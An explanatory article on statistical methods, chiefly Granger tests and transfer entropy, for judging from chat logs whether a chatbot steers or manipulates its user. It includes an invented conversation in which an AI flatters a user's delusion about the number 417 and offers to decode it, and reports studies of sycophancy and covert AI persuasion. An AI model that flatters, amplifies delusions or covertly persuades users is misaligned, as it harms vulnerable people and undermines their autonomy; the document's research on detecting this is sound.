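# Granger-Style Tests of Whether a Chatbot Steers Its User: What Conversation Logs Can Show

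## Chat logs as time series

Granger-style tests are statistical checks of whether one series of measurements helps predict another. Economists first used them on data such as output and prices. A chatbot log holds every message between the user and the AI in order. A researcher converts each message to a number, puts the user's numbers in one series and the AI's in another, and checks whether the past of either series improves the forecast of the other.

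When a person talks to a chatbot for weeks and ends up more convinced of a strange idea, or more upset, than at the start, the practical question is which of them influenced the other. Press reports and lawsuits have blamed chatbots for such outcomes. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) contrast this charge with a rival account, in which the user's beliefs would have developed in much the same way whatever the chatbot wrote. They point out that television and radio have long shaped the content of delusions without necessarily causing them. Reading the transcript may not settle the matter, because a chatbot that leads the user and one that merely agrees can produce very similar text.

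### From messages to scores

In an invented conversation of six turns, a user mentions seeing the number 417 on a receipt and on a bus, and wonders whether that is odd. The AI replies that repetitions can carry meaning and suggests keeping a list. The user reports four more sightings and finds them hard to explain as chance. The AI calls the pattern remarkable. The user writes that somebody is using the number to contact them, and the AI offers to help decode it.

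A rater now scores each message from 0 to 10 for how strongly it endorses the idea that the number is a signal. In the order user 1, AI 1, user 2, AI 2, user 3, AI 3, the scores are 2, 5, 4, 7, 7 and 8. One user message and the AI's reply to it make a turn pair, numbered t, and the conversation has three of them:

| Turn pair (t) | User's score | AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 |
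| 3 | 7 | 8 |

The rater can be a person or a program. Mehta and colleagues had a language model label whether each message endorsed a delusion. Human raters who labeled a sample of the same messages agreed only moderately with one another, so some of the variation in such a series is labeling noise.

The choice of scale also affects the result. Suppose the rater marks every score of 5 or more as a yes. The user's series becomes no, no, yes, and the AI's becomes yes, yes, yes. A constant series cannot help predict anything, so a test on these labels would find no effect of the AI on the user, even if the AI's steady agreement persuaded the user.

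### Forecasting one speaker from the other

Many series are partly predictable from their own past. Econlib's *Clive W. J. Granger* gives the example of gross domestic product, where figures for the past few years yield an imperfect forecast for the current quarter. A regression on past values is a formula that forecasts a value from earlier ones, using weights that a computer chooses to keep the errors small. The lag is the number of turns between the earlier message and the one being predicted. The forecast error is the gap between the forecast and the actual score.

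The 417 conversation is short enough to work by hand. A forecaster who predicts the user's next score by adding 1 to the user's last one forecasts 3 and 5 for user 2 and user 3. The true scores are 4 and 7, so the errors are 1 and 2. If the forecaster instead averages the user's last score with the AI's last score and adds a half, the forecasts become 4 and 6, and the errors fall to 0 and 1. Including the AI's past scores improves the forecast, which is the pattern researchers look for in a Granger test.

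But another rule, one and a half times the user's last score plus 1, gives 4 and 7 exactly without using anything from the AI. If that rule is right, the user was escalating unaided. Six messages are too few to tell the two explanations apart, so a researcher needs a much longer log to see which rule keeps predicting the user's scores.

Even in a long log, adding a predictor almost always reduces the error a little by luck. Researchers therefore report a p-value, usually from an F-test, which is the probability of an improvement at least as large as the one observed if the AI's past scores had no predictive value. A small p-value makes luck a poor explanation, but it does not measure the size of the effect. In a log of many thousands of messages, a trivial improvement can have a tiny p-value.

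For yes/no labels, researchers predict log-odds rather than probabilities, because a weighted sum of past scores can fall outside the 0-to-1 range of a probability. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. In the conversations that Mehta and colleagues collected, 15.3 percent of user messages endorsed a delusion, so the odds were 0.18 and the log-odds were −1.71. Adding 0.69 to the log-odds doubles the odds to 0.36 and raises the probability to about 27 percent.

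### Uncertainty in bits

Some tests replace the forecast error with entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. For a variable whose outcomes have probabilities p, the entropy in bits is H = −Σ p log₂ p. *Measuring Information Transfer* (Schreiber, 2000) describes it as the average number of bits the best possible code needs per outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time has 0.47 bits because most tosses turn out as expected.

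Transfer entropy is how much one speaker's past messages reduce uncertainty about the other speaker's next message when the other speaker's own past messages are already known. Suppose that, given only the user's history, there is a 50 percent chance that the user's next message will endorse an idea, but that the chance is 90 percent after an endorsing reply from the AI and 10 percent after any other reply. Knowing which kind of reply the AI gave then cuts the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47, so the transfer entropy from AI to user is 0.53 bits.

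### Where the tests came from

The idea of judging causes by prediction goes back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. The economist Clive Granger took up the idea after studying a paper of Wiener's while thinking about links between pairs of economic series, as Hendry and Teräsvirta (2013) recount in *Clive Granger*. In *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, Granger (1969) wrote that Y causes X if all available information predicts X better than the same information without Y. He admitted that using all available information was "completely unreal" and replaced it with a chosen set of series. This made the idea testable, but it also made every result depend on the chosen set. Granger warned that "spurious causality" could arise when a series outside the set drives both series inside it.

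Granger worked through a case where the definition gives what he called "apparently silly answers". A hidden series A affects Y immediately and X one step later, so Y helps predict X without affecting it. Chat logs can fit this pattern closely. Let A be the user's real conviction, X the user's score, and Y the AI's reply. The score captures the conviction only roughly, while the AI processes the whole message, so its reply may reflect the conviction better than the score does. The reply then helps predict the user's next score even if the user ignores it.

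Granger's criterion compares only the variance of forecast errors, so he suggested in the 1969 paper that "causality in mean" might be a better name. With Paul Newbold he went further and wrote that "a better term might be temporally related". Mises Wire's *Depends on what the word “cause” means* quotes that phrase and accuses both men of abusing the English language.

Hendry and Teräsvirta report that Granger was disappointed that researchers applied his test mostly to data they already had, when he had meant them to forecast data not used to fit the model. Hendry (2017), in *Granger Causality*, objects to studies that add the lags of one series to a model of another and read a significant result as a cause. In his view, this "confuses correlations with causes" unless the researcher can prove that the model contains every variable there is. A model built from a chat log with one score per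 message has only two series, so the objection applies to it in full.

Schreiber proposed transfer entropy in 2000 because an older measure, time-delayed mutual information, could not distinguish information that passes between two systems from information they share through a common history or input. He tried both measures on the heart rate and breathing of a sleeping patient with sleep apnea. The older measure was almost equal in the two directions, while transfer entropy was larger from heart to breath than from breath to heart. Schreiber noted that both signals could instead be responding to a common external trigger. In *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, Barnett, Barrett and Seth later showed that the two measures are equivalent when the data follow a normal distribution. Switching from Granger's regressions to transfer entropy therefore does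 not by itself help a researcher establish causation.

### Earlier use on human conversations

Before anyone scored chatbot logs, *Echoes of Power* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues, 2011) applied similar reasoning to people. It measured how far speakers echo the small grammatical words, such as articles and prepositions, of the person they are answering. For each class of words, the measure is the probability that a reply contains one when the previous message did, minus the speaker's usual probability of using one in replies to that person. This is cruder than a Granger test because it compares a reply with the speaker's average and doesn't account for what the speaker said just before. It also has the same problem as the yes, yes, yes series. If one person uses an article in every message, the measure for articles is zero whatever the other person does.

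In 50,389 exchanges from the US Supreme Court, lawyers echoed Justices more than Justices echoed lawyers. Wikipedia editors echoed others less after being promoted to administrator, which suggests that echoing depends on power as well as personality. Lawyers also echoed Justices who later voted against them more than Justices who voted for them. Those were the Justices the lawyers most needed to persuade, so the speaker who adapted was also trying to influence the other. A chatbot that echoes its user's wording is adapting in the same way, so the echoing doesn't show whether it is also influencing the user.

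In *Information Transfer in Social Media*, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2011) applied transfer entropy to Twitter, using only the timing of posts. Two users with the same number of followers could differ tenfold in how well their activity predicted their followers' activity. In simulations, discarding part of the record sharply lowered the measured transfer entropy, so estimates from chat logs may be too low if users have deleted messages.

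A year later, in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Influence Based on Content Dynamics*, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2012) turned to content. They represented the topics of each tweet as a list of numbers and collected sets of three tweets, each made up of one user's tweet, a later tweet by another user, and the first user's next tweet. In a chat, a user's message, the AI's reply and the user's next message form the same pattern. Many of the strongest links joined people who neither followed nor mentioned each other. One may have been reading the other's tweets anyway, or both may have been following the same news. The method ruled out only the user's own recent tweets as an explanation, and they conceded that outside events are difficult to account for.

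More recently, *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) studied conversations that include persuasion and therapy. It used large language models to estimate how predictable each whole message is, instead of using topic scores.

*Does Smartphone Use Drive our Emotions or vice versa?* (Sarsenbayeva, Marini and colleagues, 2020) had already tested the direction of influence between technology and its user's emotions. The researchers followed 30 people for two weeks, logging their app use and reading emotion from their faces through the phone's front camera. Using a different method, convergent cross mapping, they found that app use drove emotion more often than emotion drove app use, though the direction was reversed for several kinds of app. They left out anger and fear because the software recognized anger in only about half of the test images and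 fear in 7.5 percent.

### Why researchers use logs

Chat logs are plentiful, and nobody has to stage the conversations. The study by Mehta and colleagues covered 390,447 messages from nineteen people's conversations, an average of more than 20,000 per person, counting the chatbots' messages. The order of events is also clear, since each chatbot message is complete before the user replies to it. Economic data often show the order less clearly. Granger noted that when the sampling period is too long, a one-way influence can look like feedback. Scoring every message avoids this problem, but averaging the scores by day or by conversation would bring it back.

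An experiment would give stronger evidence than chat logs. Mehta and colleagues call a controlled manipulation of the chatbot's behavior the gold standard, but they rule it out for delusions as unethical. Some participants would receive replies that might deepen a false belief. This objection is weaker for mild opinions and passing moods, where researchers can vary the replies with little risk. For the most serious harms, chat logs may remain the best evidence available.

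An analyst of such a log first has to determine whether the AI affected the user at all, meaning that user 3 would have read differently if AI 2 had been different. If it did, the analyst then has to determine whether the effect was steering, meaning that the AI rather than the user set the direction. In the 417 conversation, the AI may well have moved the user from 4 to 7 by repeating the user's own suspicion in stronger words. Whether that counts as steering depends on how the term is defined.

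## What counts as steering a user

An AI message influences a user if the user's later belief or emotion would have been different had the message been different. Let U(a) be the score of the user's next message after the AI's actual reply a, and U(b) the score it would have had if the AI had sent some other reply b at the same point in the conversation. The influence of a compared with b is U(a) − U(b). The log shows U(a), but an analyst has to estimate U(b) because the AI never sent b. In the 417 conversation, the AI called the pattern remarkable at turn 2, and the user's next message scored 7. If that message would have scored 4 after a reply about coincidence, the influence was 3 points.

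Steering is influence that moves the user in a direction set by the AI rather than by the user's own messages. An AI is responsive when its messages depend on what the user has said. Nearly every chatbot reply is responsive. For example, a question about train times gets an answer about train times. Mirroring is a narrower kind of responsiveness in which the AI repeats the user's tone or belief.

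One way to work out who set the direction is to imagine the same AI with a second user, who thinks the 417 sightings are pure chance. The AI is mirroring if it agrees with this user too and makes them surer that it is chance, and steering if it persuades them of the signal theory. The check fails for a chatbot that always disagrees, because it pushes believers toward chance and doubters toward the signal theory, although neither group asked for it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers instructed a chatbot to argue covertly against each participant's position on universal basic income. The chatbot was trying to steer people but, as the title indicates, had little effect on their views.

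A speaker can be responsive, steer, do both or do neither:

| | Steers | Does not steer |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive | A therapist who adapts to each answer in order to lead a client out of a fear | A mirror that repeats the user's mood back |
| Not responsive | A scripted advocate who makes the same case for a policy whatever the user writes | An unrelated text, such as a weather report pasted in after every message |

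A therapist can base every reply on what the client says and still lead the client to a conclusion the therapist had in mind. So evidence that a chatbot follows its user closely does not rule out steering. A chatbot that only repeats what its user says does not steer, but it can still influence the user, because hearing a suspicion repeated may strengthen it.

Unlike steering, persuasion requires an aim. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, define persuasion in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) as any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behavior. They treat manipulation as the harmful part of persuasion, in which the persuader deliberately gets around the other person's reasoning by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. In rational persuasion, the goal is open and the listener can examine the evidence and reject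 it.

### Compared with what

Suppose somebody knew how the 417 user's third message would have scored in four other circumstances. The numbers are invented:

| What the user would have had instead of the AI's reply | User's score | Influence of the actual reply |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral reply about coincidence | 4 | +3 |
| No reply | 6 | +1 |
| An hour of writing in a journal | 7 | 0 |
| A reply from a more flattering model | 9 | −2 |

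The AI raised the user's conviction by 3 points compared with a neutral reply. It had no effect compared with writing in a journal, because the user would have become just as convinced alone, and it lowered the user's conviction compared with a more flattering model. All three results are correct, so whether the AI steered the user depends on the comparison.

Real experiments have the same feature. Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking with GPT-3 (an early OpenAI language model), talking with an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. GPT-3 and the stranger reduced loneliness by about the same amount, and the other two activities did not reduce it. The chatbot therefore looks helpful if the alternative is YouTube, but makes no difference if the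 alternative is talking with a stranger. It might look harmful compared with time spent with friends or family, which the researchers did not test.

Tappin raises a similar problem with a study of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter their users. People who discussed a real personal conflict with a sycophantic AI ended up more convinced that they were right than people who discussed one with a non-sycophantic AI. But in one experiment, the researchers told the non-sycophantic AI to regard the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. A sympathetic spouse would be a very different comparison, and might be more sycophantic than either AI.

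Tappin argues that the right comparison depends on the purpose. To learn what chatbots do to society, researchers should compare them with whatever people would otherwise have been doing. To judge a single reply, they would learn more by comparing it with a different reply at the same point. Akbulut and colleagues had their control group read information cards that favored one option, as the AI did in the other groups. Their results therefore show what a conversation adds to one-sided information, which may be less than the effect of the conversation compared with nothing.

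The easiest baseline to get from a log is the user's own starting point. The 417 user went from 4 to 7, so by this measure the AI caused all 3 points of the change. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, object that people change without being manipulated, and that many changes are good for them. Some researchers instead estimate how a person would have changed without the system, but Carroll and colleagues point out that "without the system" is unclear. For a recommender system, which picks the posts a person sees, it could mean random posts, newest posts first, a competitor's recommendations or no platform at all.

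Other comparisons assume a view of which influence is acceptable. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, compare chatbots with deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens read balanced briefings, question experts and discuss an issue in small groups. They had more than 4,000 Americans discuss policy with one of six AI models, while a control group chatted with an AI about travel. Opinions tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls. But unlike the poll on US policy, the AI conversations did not reduce partisan polarization. The researchers acknowledge that a model could move people in the "right" direction with faulty arguments.

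### Requests, facts and amplification

Suppose the 417 user now asks the AI to talk them out of the idea. The AI explains how often a three-digit number turns up by chance, and the user's belief score falls from 7 to 3. The AI influenced the user, but the user chose the direction, so this is not steering. But the belief scores don't capture the request. They show a skeptical AI followed by a more skeptical user, as they would if the AI had started arguing unasked.

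Not all influence should be treated as bad. Carroll and colleagues note that a person could consent to it, for example by asking a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics. Kroner Dale and colleagues warn that a model rewarded for leaving opinions unchanged might hinder people who want to change theirs.

Many requests for advice leave the direction open. A user who asks whether to quit a job has invited influence, but the AI decides which way to push, so its advice is steering with permission. The user has not agreed to advice that serves an advertiser, however. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) lists advertisers, platform operators and model developers among the parties whose commercial incentives can shape an AI agent's behavior.

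A sad user who asks for comfort has chosen a direction, and an AI that cheers them up is doing what they asked. But the comfort can come with influence they didn't ask for. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) uses the term "stealth influence" for pressure "under the guise of care or expertise", such as warm and gentle repetition that makes one course of action feel like the user's own. It concludes that surface consent is not evidence of autonomy. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) notes that personalization can blur the line between support and exploitation. If the AI lifts the user's mood and also persuades them to stop calling their friends, the user asked only for the change in mood, yet a researcher who scores only mood would record a success.

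An AI can also steer a user with true information. If it volunteers a calculation of how likely the coincidences are by chance, and the user gives up the theory that they are signals, the AI set the direction. But this is also rational persuasion, since the user can check the calculation, so steering is not necessarily wrong. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) blurs the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation. Its definition gives special weight to hidden or unfair methods, but it also treats a significant opinion shift as a sign of "successful persuasion and manipulation", which counts a user who accepts a correction the same as one who believes a lie.

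Even an accurate message can be harmful. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to stop a traveler from boarding a plane by telling them about real, recent crashes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses a surgeon who can describe the same operation as having a 90 percent survival rate or a 10 percent fatality rate. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose the operation when they hear the survival rate.

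In the original 417 conversation, the AI built on a suspicion the user already had. Under the definition, this is amplification, or influence in a direction the user supplied, rather than steering. The AI's suggestion to keep a list comes closer to steering, because the user had not raised it and it may have led to the four further sightings. A chatbot that doesn't steer can still do harm, because amplification can do as much damage as steering. For example, amplification that takes a user from 4 to 10 may leave them worse off than steering that takes them from 4 to 5.

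An AI can also steer without anybody intending it. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) argues that a chatbot's single answer funnels users toward popular views, whereas a page of search results typically shows a range of sources. This counts as steering compared with the search page, but perhaps not compared with another chatbot, since popular models tend to give similar answers. It could also be manipulation, but only if manipulation doesn't require intent.

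### Accounts of manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most accounts into three groups, which define it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. Ordinary cases raise problems for all three. If manipulation has to be hidden, then nagging and guilt trips do not qualify, because the target almost always notices them. Trickery describes what Iago does to Othello but not peer pressure. Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation is too broad, since it would include graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview.

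Carroll and colleagues break manipulation by AI systems into incentive, intent, covertness and harm. An incentive exists if changing the user would increase the reward the system receives in training. Researchers can look for one by drawing a causal influence diagram, a graph that links the system's decisions, the things they affect and the reward. If a path from decision to reward runs through the user's beliefs, the system has an incentive to change them. It may still never do so, for instance if it had too little training to learn how.

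Intent is meant to identify systems that reliably act on such incentives. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective. One stricter definition they review requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefited from it. Checking what a system foresaw requires access to its internal model of the world, which in a language model is implicit and hard to read.

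Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Researchers could ask users, but users may misunderstand how the system works, and the question itself can prompt them to say yes. Assessing harm raises the problem of comparison again, and people also disagree about the values involved. No measurement can settle whether a chatbot harms somebody by making them more left-wing or more religious.

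Whether manipulation requires intent is still an open question. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to want someone to do something and be reckless about how one gets them to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an algorithm that tries out notifications and page layouts and keeps whatever increases use. It might settle on designs that people would call manipulative if a human had chosen them. Philosophers could drop the intent requirement, deny that the algorithm manipulates, say that it manipulates in a looser sense, or attribute the manipulation to a careless designer. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) comes closest to the last option. It suggests inferring a system's intent from its designers, its product, its user or its foreseeable effects.

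### The EU's ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The techniques must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behavior by making them appreciably less able to make an informed decision. They must also lead people to a decision they "would not have otherwise taken", in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Under European Commission guidelines, all of these conditions must be met, and there must be a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behavior and the harm.

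The words "or the effect" mean that a company can break the rule without aiming to distort anyone's behavior. According to *Recital 29*, a passage of the Act that explains the ban, the company need not intend significant harm either. The recital covers techniques that people are aware of but cannot resist, so a technique need not be covert. It exempts lawful psychological treatment, such as treatment given with the patient's explicit consent, and does not class common and legitimate advertising practices as manipulative in themselves.

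The ban requires a decision, so the 417 user's growing conviction would not trigger it. Even if the user quit a job to decode the number, a regulator would have to identify a prohibited technique and establish that the user would otherwise have stayed. Tappin found no specified baseline for that judgment in the Act or the guidelines. The law firm Freshfields points out that the guidelines are not binding and that the Court of Justice of the EU has the final say on interpretation. The ban became enforceable in August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported early in 2026 that no authority had announced any enforcement action. In mid-2026, Tappin was still waiting for the first major case.

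### What a log can bear on

A chat log is best suited to studying responsiveness and mirroring. A researcher can measure how closely the AI's scores follow the user's and how often the AI repeats the user's claims. With access to the model, the researcher can also change a user message and see how the reply changes. Nobody can rerun the user, so evidence of influence from a log alone is indirect. If the AI's earlier scores improve a forecast of the user's later scores, the researcher can call that influence only by assuming something about what the user would have written after a different reply.

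The order of ideas also matters for steering. If the signal theory first appears in an AI message, the AI is a more plausible source than if the user brought it up, though the user may have read about it elsewhere. A single belief score per message does not show who introduced an idea, so someone has to read the text for new ideas and requests.

Reading a log can also reveal lies, flattery and pressure, which are possible signs of manipulation, but it doesn't show whether they influenced the user. Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative cues in their AI's messages separately from changes in participants' beliefs and behavior, and the frequency of the cues did not consistently predict those changes. Covert influence is harder to identify from a log, because a user who never mentions the AI's influence may be unaware of it or may not mind it.

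Conversation logs contain little evidence of incentive or intent. The training setup is better evidence of an incentive than any conversation, and an operator's hidden instruction to promote a product would reveal more about intent than a forecast of the user's next score. A predictability test cannot show whether influence is legitimate. Suppose two users' scores each fall from 7 to 3 after an AI message that scores 1, but one AI gave correct arithmetic and the other invented a statistic. If the rest of the scores also match, a Granger test gives the same result for both. Methods that use the full wording could give different results, but the difference would not measure honesty. Goodall and colleagues found that information flowed mainly from persuaders to the people they were persuading, which could happen with good reasons or bad ones.

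## Granger's test on alternating turns

Granger's test compares two regressions that predict the same series. Let Uₜ be the score of the user's message in turn pair t, and Aₜ the score of the AI's reply in that pair. To find out whether the AI's messages help predict the user's, an analyst first fits a regression on the user's own last p scores:

Uₜ = a + b₁Uₜ₋₁ + … + bₚUₜ₋ₚ + error

This is the restricted model. The unrestricted model adds the AI's last p scores:

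Uₜ = a + b₁Uₜ₋₁ + … + bₚUₜ₋ₚ + c₁Aₜ₋₁ + … + cₚAₜ₋ₚ + error

Both models use the weights that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. The null hypothesis is that every c is zero, meaning that the AI's past scores add nothing to the forecast. The F statistic compares the drop in squared error with the error that remains:

F = [(E₀ − E₁) / p] ÷ [E₁ / (n − 2p − 1)]

Here E₀ is the sum of squared errors in the restricted model, E₁ is the sum in the unrestricted model, and n is the number of messages the analyst can predict. The unrestricted model has 2p + 1 weights, which are a constant and p for each speaker. The degrees of freedom are n − (2p + 1), the number of data points to spare after fitting. If the null hypothesis is true, F is usually close to 1. A much larger F gives a small p-value. To test the opposite direction, the analyst swaps U and A.

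The F-test is a practical substitute for Granger's definition. Hendry explains that the definition concerns the whole distribution of the remaining series, but in practice researchers check whether dropping some variables worsens a model's fit.

### A worked example

Suppose a log has 41 turn pairs and a mood score for every message. For both speakers, each score's deviation from the average is half the previous message's deviation plus an unpredictable amount. The user and the AI therefore influence each other equally.

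The analyst uses a lag of 1. The first turn pair has nothing before it, which leaves 40 messages to predict and 37 degrees of freedom. When the analyst predicts the user's mood from the user's previous score alone, the squared errors add up to 50. Adding the AI's previous score reduces the sum to 40. So F = 10 ÷ (40/37) = 9.25, with a p-value of about 0.004, and the analyst rejects the null hypothesis.

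In the other direction, predicting the AI's score from only its own last score also leaves a sum of squared errors of 50. Adding the user's score from the previous turn pair lowers the sum only to 49. F is 1 ÷ (49/37) = 0.76, and the p-value is about 0.39.

Each speaker follows the other equally, even though these results seem to show that the AI leads and the user follows.

### The message the AI is answering

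The error comes from the numbering. The user writes first in each turn pair, so the AI's reply t comes after user message t and before user message t+1. The AI-to-user test predicts Uₜ from Aₜ₋₁, the reply the user has just read. But the user-to-AI test predicts Aₜ from Uₜ₋₁ and leaves out Uₜ, the message the AI is answering. In the invented log, Uₜ₋₁ affects Aₜ only through Aₜ₋₁, which the restricted model already includes, so Uₜ₋₁ provides no further information about Aₜ.

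To treat both directions alike, each equation needs the latest message from the other speaker. With a lag of 1, the correct pair is:

Aₜ = a + bAₜ₋₁ + cUₜ + error

Uₜ₊₁ = a′ + b′Uₜ + c′Aₜ + error

For longer lags, the analyst adds older messages from both speakers to each equation. The corrected test gives the same result in both directions:

| Test | Squared error without the other speaker | Squared error with the other speaker | F | p-value |
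|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's last reply predicts user's next message | 50 | 40 | 9.25 | 0.004 |
| User's message from the previous pair predicts AI's reply | 50 | 49 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| User's message from the same pair predicts AI's reply | 50 | 40 | 9.25 | 0.004 |

Standard software uses only earlier rows of a table as predictors. For the user-to-AI test, the analyst can move the user's column up one row, so that the message each reply answers is in the row above it. The AI-to-user test needs the original table. Putting Aₜ into the equation for Uₜ would be a mistake, because the reply Aₜ comes after the message Uₜ.

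*CausalMoE* (2026), which presents a large model for finding Granger links, lists "no instantaneous effects" among the standard assumptions for treating such links as causal. Numbering by turn pair breaks this assumption because it gives the user's message and the reply it affects the same time index t. Giving successive messages different values of t avoids the problem.

Researchers who studied married couples dealt with this long before chatbots. Górecka, Foryś and Piotrowska (2015), in *Description of the emotional states of communicating people by mathematical model*, recount an experiment by the psychologist John Gottman. He observed 73 couples as they talked for 15 minutes about a difficult subject, with wife and husband speaking alternately. Each spouse's score in a round was the number of positive signals minus the number of negative ones. Gottman and the mathematician James Murray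 described the scores with two equations:

Wₜ₊₁ = I(Hₜ) + r₁Wₜ + a

Hₜ₊₁ = J(Wₜ₊₁) + r₂Hₜ + b

W and H are the wife's and husband's scores, and r₁ and r₂ measure how much each spouse's mood carries over from the previous round. The functions I and J describe how each spouse influences the other, and they need not be linear. The husband's equation includes the wife's score from the same round because, as Górecka and colleagues note, the wife talked first. In a chat log, the user takes the wife's place and the AI takes the husband's. *Stable Relationships* (Ganzfried, 2022) instead models both partners as acting at the same time, so each responds only to the previous round. That model would be wrong for a chatbot, which responds to what the user wrote in the same round.

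Mehta and colleagues avoid the problem by numbering each speaker's messages separately. To predict a message, they count the delusional messages the other speaker has sent since the message's sender last wrote. This also works when a user sends two messages in a row, which strict numbering by pairs can't handle.

A chatbot computes its reply from the message it is answering, so the user-to-AI test will often give a very small p-value when the analyst includes that message. This result is evidence only that the chatbot responds to what the user writes.

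### Choosing the lag

A cross-lagged model predicts each speaker's score from both speakers' earlier scores. Researchers also use such models to study mood in chatbot conversations. *Variation in emotion dynamics over time is associated with future relationship outcomes*, a study of couples, describes a lag of 1 as the most common choice. A lag of 1 keeps the model small, but older messages can then affect the next score only through the latest ones.

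If that assumption fails, the AI can appear to have an effect that actually comes from the user's own history. Suppose a user's anger lasts for three messages, and the AI's replies reflect it. A model with only the user's last score captures only part of that anger, so the AI's last reply may improve the prediction of the user's next score even if the user ignored the reply. Adding more of the user's earlier scores to the model would reduce the problem.

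*Bayesian Spectral Emotion Transition Discovery from Multi-Annotator Disagreement* (2026) checked the one-step assumption on EmotionLines, a collection of dialogues with emotion labels. It compared the observed links between emotions two steps apart with the links that a one-step model implies. The average gap was 0.039, where 0 is a perfect match, compared with 0.067 when assuming no link. One step was a fair approximation on average, but the gap for anger was 0.093. This may be because anger persists through an argument. Researchers would particularly want to study anger in chatbot logs.

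Some analysts try several lags and pick the one with the smallest p-value. A contributor to the software mailing list thread *How to use statsmodels' Granger causality test to measure the lag* doubts that this reveals anything about the true delay, and suggests looking instead at the weight on each earlier message, which should be large at the true delay.

### Short logs and many tests

Each extra lag removes one more turn pair from the start of the log and adds two weights to the unrestricted model. With p lags, a log of T turn pairs therefore leaves T − 3p − 1 degrees of freedom.

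| Turn pairs | Lag | Usable points | Weights | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 1 | 40 | 3 | 37 |
| 20 | 1 | 19 | 3 | 16 |
| 20 | 5 | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| 17 | 5 | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 11 | None; the test is impossible |

With 10 turn pairs and a lag of 5, there are more weights than data points. Infinitely many sets of weights then fit the scores perfectly, and the analyst has no way to choose among them.

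Twenty turn pairs are enough to fit the model, but the test would usually miss a real but moderate influence. F has to exceed 6.26 for the p-value to fall below 0.05, so the AI's five scores must remove about 89 percent of the error left by the user's own scores. Even meaningless scores would remove about 56 percent on average, because five extra weights can fit a lot of noise in 15 data points.

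Software can make a short log look more informative than it is. statsmodels, a free Python library, reports four versions of the test. Two use the F distribution, and two use the chi-square distribution, which is accurate only for long series. According to its documentation, all four give similar results, but they may not for 20 turn pairs with a lag of 5. In that case, an F statistic of 1 is ordinary, with a p-value of about 0.5. The usual chi-square formula, applied to the same errors, gives a statistic of 18.75 and a p-value of about 0.002.

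Given a maximum lag of 5, the library runs the test at every lag from 1 to 5. An analyst who does this in both directions for mood, message length and topic has run 30 tests. With a threshold of 0.05, one or two will be significant on average even if neither speaker's messages predict the other's. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 79 percent. The tests overlap, so the real figure is probably lower, but still far above 5 percent. To reduce this risk, the analyst can choose one lag and one score before looking at the data, or divide the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0017.

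### Scores that drift

The usual p-values also assume that each series is stationary, meaning that its average, spread and dependence on its own past stay the same throughout the log. A user's belief score that climbs from 2 to 9 over a month is not stationary. If the AI's score climbs over the same month, the two can appear to predict each other just because both are rising.

A common remedy is to analyze changes instead of levels. The user's scores of 2, 4 and 7 in the 417 conversation become changes of 2 and 3. This can alter the results considerably. *Predicting stock prices with ChatGPT-annotated Reddit sentiment* (2025) tested whether GameStop's share price helped predict the number of emojis in Reddit posts. The p-value was 0.03 for the original series and 0.10 for the stationary version, so the result was no longer significant. For the emotional tone of the posts, the p-value fell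 from 0.93 to 0.14.

Using changes also alters the question to whether a jump in the AI's score precedes a jump in the user's. An AI that agrees equally strongly in every message has no jumps, so the test would miss its effect, as it did with the yes, yes, yes series. When escalation is gradual, using changes may remove the pattern that people were worried about.

Granger tests can also give false results when the scores are stationary. Anderson, Deistler and Dufour (2016) worked out when measurement noise creates Granger causality that the true series do not have, and found that noise that is small relative to the signal causes only a small distortion. This offers little reassurance about delusion labels, because human raters agree on them only moderately. Filtering a series can also create false links, so an analyst who tries to reduce noise by replacing each score with an average of the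 last few may introduce them.

### Pooling conversations

Most conversations are too short to test alone, so researchers combine them into a panel, a data set of many short series. For example, 200 conversations of 10 turn pairs each, with a lag of 1, supply 1,800 usable points. Lags must not cross from one conversation into the next, or the analyst will treat the end of one chat as the cause of the next one's opening. Mehta and colleagues reset their measures of past influence to zero at the start of each conversation.

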